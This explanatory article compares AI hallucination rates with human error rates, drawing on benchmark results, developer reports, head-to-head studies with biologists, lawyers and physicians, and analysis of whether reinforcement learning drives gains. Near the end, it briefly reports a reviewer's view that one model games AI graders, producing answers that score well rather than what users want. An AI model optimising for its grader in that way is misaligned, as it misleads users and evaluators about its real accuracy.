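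Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from several companies. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and got at least one answer right in every family of related prompts. When these five had to succeed consistently across repeats and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The weaker models fell much further, with rates of succeeding every time up to 80 percentage points lower than their rates of succeeding at least once.

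The drop among the best models is about what independent errors would produce. A model that is right 98% of the time would get four answers in a row right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), and one that is right 96% of the time would do so about 85% of the time. Their inconsistency therefore isn't evidence of a weakness beyond their ordinary error rate, though even small error rates add up quickly.

These scores are also a poor measure of factual reliability, because 73% of the wrong answers across the exam involved visual perception. If the errors of the five best models split the same way, their mistakes on text and symbols amount to only about 0.5% to 1% of all prompts. Extra reasoning time helped much more on text and symbol prompts than on pictures. Kelly and colleagues describe the prompts as easy, but that isn't a measured human score, and people who answered 544 of them would make some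 careless mistakes.

### What developers report

Developers can see the questions that people ask their models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported results on anonymised prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its whole answers were only 18% less likely to contain an error.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, errors are independent, and the share of false claims falls by a third, from 6% to 4%. The share of answers with at least one error then falls from 71% to 56%, a reduction of about 21%. If the share of false claims had started at 0.5%, the same improvement would have cut the share of flawed answers by almost a third. The smaller gain per answer suggests that false claims were common on these prompts. OpenAI chose prompts that had already caused trouble,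 so this is unsurprising, and the results don't show how often ordinary answers contain errors.

Google's claims are harder to assess. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon cuts unsupported statements twice as much as Argon did. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reports that Neon, a cheaper model released after Carbon, had the company's "lowest rate of lies yet" in internal tests. Without the questions, grading rules or rates, outsiders can't compare these results with other companies' results or with people's.

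### People and models on the same task

The best evidence on whether models match people comes from studies that give both the same work. PaperQA2, a system that searches and reads scientific papers, was an early success. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski et al., 2024) tested it against biologists on multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Both the system and the biologists could reply that they had too little information. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

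| | Right | Right among attempted | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% | 11% | 23% |
| Biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% | 24% | 8% |

PaperQA2 found about as many right answers as the biologists but gave fewer than half as many wrong ones, because it declined more of the questions it would have got wrong. The system also wrote encyclopaedia articles about human genes. Experts who didn't know where each statement came from judged about 86% of its statements supported, compared with 71% in the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's entries on individual genes are not among its most carefully edited, so the comparison somewhat favours the system.

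In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared four AI systems, including ChatGPT with web search, with practising lawyers on American legal research questions. The AI systems answered accurately about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the lawyers, who worked without AI. But lawyers who gave a wrong answer in the test might well have checked it again before filing anything in court.

Williams and colleagues (2025), however, found that a GPT-4 model made more errors than physicians when writing hospital discharge summaries. Doctors reviewed 100 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the model, without knowing which was which. They rated the overall quality as similar, but found an average of 2.91 errors per summary in the model's and 1.82 in the physicians'. The model is now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

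Google DeepMind's fact-checking system, SAFE, was usually right when it disagreed with crowdworkers, but crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, are not the most careful fact-checkers available.

For a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular AI assistants. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a major problem with accuracy in 20%. Sources found a factual error in about half of the stories in the American newspapers, but these figures can't show whether the assistants or the newspapers are more reliable. Journalists judged the assistants, while people quoted in the stories judged the newspapers. A newspaper story also usually makes more claims than a chatbot's answer.

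The way designers chose the questions for well-known academic benchmarks distorts comparisons between models and people. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that experts score about 90% in their own fields on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, while the best model had reached 48.4% by February 2026. The designers had automatically rejected every question that the models of the time could answer, and any group would look ignorant on a test that excluded the questions it could answer. Experts also have the advantage of being scored only in their own fields.

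By contrast, leading models do better than human experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Artificial Analysis puts experts with doctorates at 65% and skilled non-experts with web access at 34%, while leading models have scored above 90% since late 2025. This shows that the models can answer difficult exam questions better than most specialists, but multiple-choice tests also reward guessing.

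In these studies, models did best on narrow questions with answers that could be looked up, particularly when the people they were compared with were working quickly or outside their specialism. They did worse than a physician at summarizing a patient's whole record, where every omission or misreading counts as an error. None of the studies tested people with unlimited time and a colleague to check their work, which is the standard reference publishers aim for.

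### Have models already caught up?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that models probably hallucinate less than people but in more surprising ways, and that the answer depends on how one measures it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more sceptical that month, complaining that models still had too many holes and got too many obvious questions wrong. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in February 2026 that AI no longer hallucinates.

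Huang's claim is false if taken literally. Every model in these tests makes things up occasionally, including Argon, which gives a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. Amodei's claim is more defensible, but he didn't specify which people he meant. It is probably true if the comparison is with someone who answers specialist questions from memory and won't admit when they don't know. PaperQA2 and the legal comparison support it for some professionals working with sources. The SimpleQA trainer is a counterexample, having made fewer mistakes than Google's search summaries on the same test without being a subject expert.

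Amodei's point about surprise holds up better, and it matters to anyone who checks a model's work. An editor knows that a tired reporter may misspell a name or reverse two digits, but may not expect a fluent, well-organised memo to cite a court case that never existed. Nor may the editor expect a system that can solve a hard physics problem to miscount the mugs in a photograph. People catch errors partly by knowing where to look, so even if a model makes fewer errors than a person, more of them could go uncorrected because they are unfamiliar.

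### What an error rate leaves out

Two sources with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm, partly because people often signal which of their statements are doubtful, through hesitation or a note in the margin. Suppose an assistant and a colleague each make five mistakes in 100 answers, but the colleague marks ten answers as uncertain, including four of the wrong ones. Checking those ten leaves one mistake in the colleague's work. The assistant marks none, so finding its mistakes means checking all 100 answers. Models can also signal doubt, as Damani and colleagues showed by training for honest confidence, but AA-Omniscience gives them no credit for it.

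A model's errors also spread differently from those of careful people. If 10,000 people each ask a different librarian the same question, and librarians are wrong 5% of the time, about 500 people get a wrong answer and the other 9,500 can correct them. If they all ask one model that is consistently wrong about this question, nearly all of them get the same wrong answer, even though the model's average error rate over many questions could also be 5%. Asking a second librarian is a useful check, since two independent librarians would both be wrong only 0.25% of the time, whereas asking the same model twice may produce the same mistake.

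The Decoder calculates that even at 91% accuracy, Google's search summaries would produce millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions, so the real number is probably lower. The summaries can also differ between identical searches made seconds apart, so not everyone sees the same error, but errors are harder to notice and report.

Courts have held both users and a developer responsible for AI mistakes. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court fined two lawyers more than $110,000 over 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. In these cases, the penalty fell on the people who filed the documents. But in May 2026, according to Voss, a Munich court ruled Google directly liable for harmful errors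 in its AI Overviews because they were the company's own statements. If other courts agree, developers would have a stronger financial reason to reduce errors, or to have their models decline more questions.

American newspapers corrected very few of the inaccurate stories in Maier's follow-up study, so human institutions do not always handle errors better. But a reader can complain to a named editor, and a professional who keeps making serious mistakes may lose clients or a licence. A developer can correct a model for all its users at once, while a newspaper has no equivalent way to correct its reporters. However, nothing obliges the developer to tell people who have already relied on the wrong answer.

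### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

The rise in AA-Omniscience scores doesn't prove that RL works, although some of the changes look like what a factuality reward would produce. The Decoder notes that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released about three months apart. Such a large, fast drop is more likely to reflect more frequent abstention than a large gain in knowledge. RL could make a model abstain more, but so could supervised training on matched "I don't know" labels or a different instruction hidden from the user, and Google hasn't published enough about the training to tell which was responsible.

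The *HalluHard* results show how many other things affect the outcome:

| Change | Average hallucination rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 | 85.1% | 71.8% |
| Reasoning turned on: GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| Newer model: GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, both with reasoning | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| Search turned on: Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Giving a model access to search produced the largest improvement. Larger models also did substantially better, probably because they store more facts. These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, because developers may train models of different sizes differently and often use RL to teach models to reason and search. Reasoning doesn't guarantee improvement either, since DeepSeek's reasoning model had a slightly higher hallucination rate (76.8%) than its ordinary chat model (75.8%).

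RL can also make test results harder to interpret. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement of factual errors. But language models grade AA-Omniscience and *HalluHard*, and they also checked the AI Overviews. If developers train models against similar graders, some of the measured gain could come from answers that suit the grader rather than from fewer factual errors.

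A developer would have to train two copies of a commercial model on the same data to show that RL caused its progress, one with a factuality reward and one with the best supervised alternative, then test both with and without search. TruthRL and KARL made comparisons of this kind on small open models. Outsiders can see that the top-ranked models of late 2026 make fewer errors than earlier models, but not how much of the improvement is due to RL.
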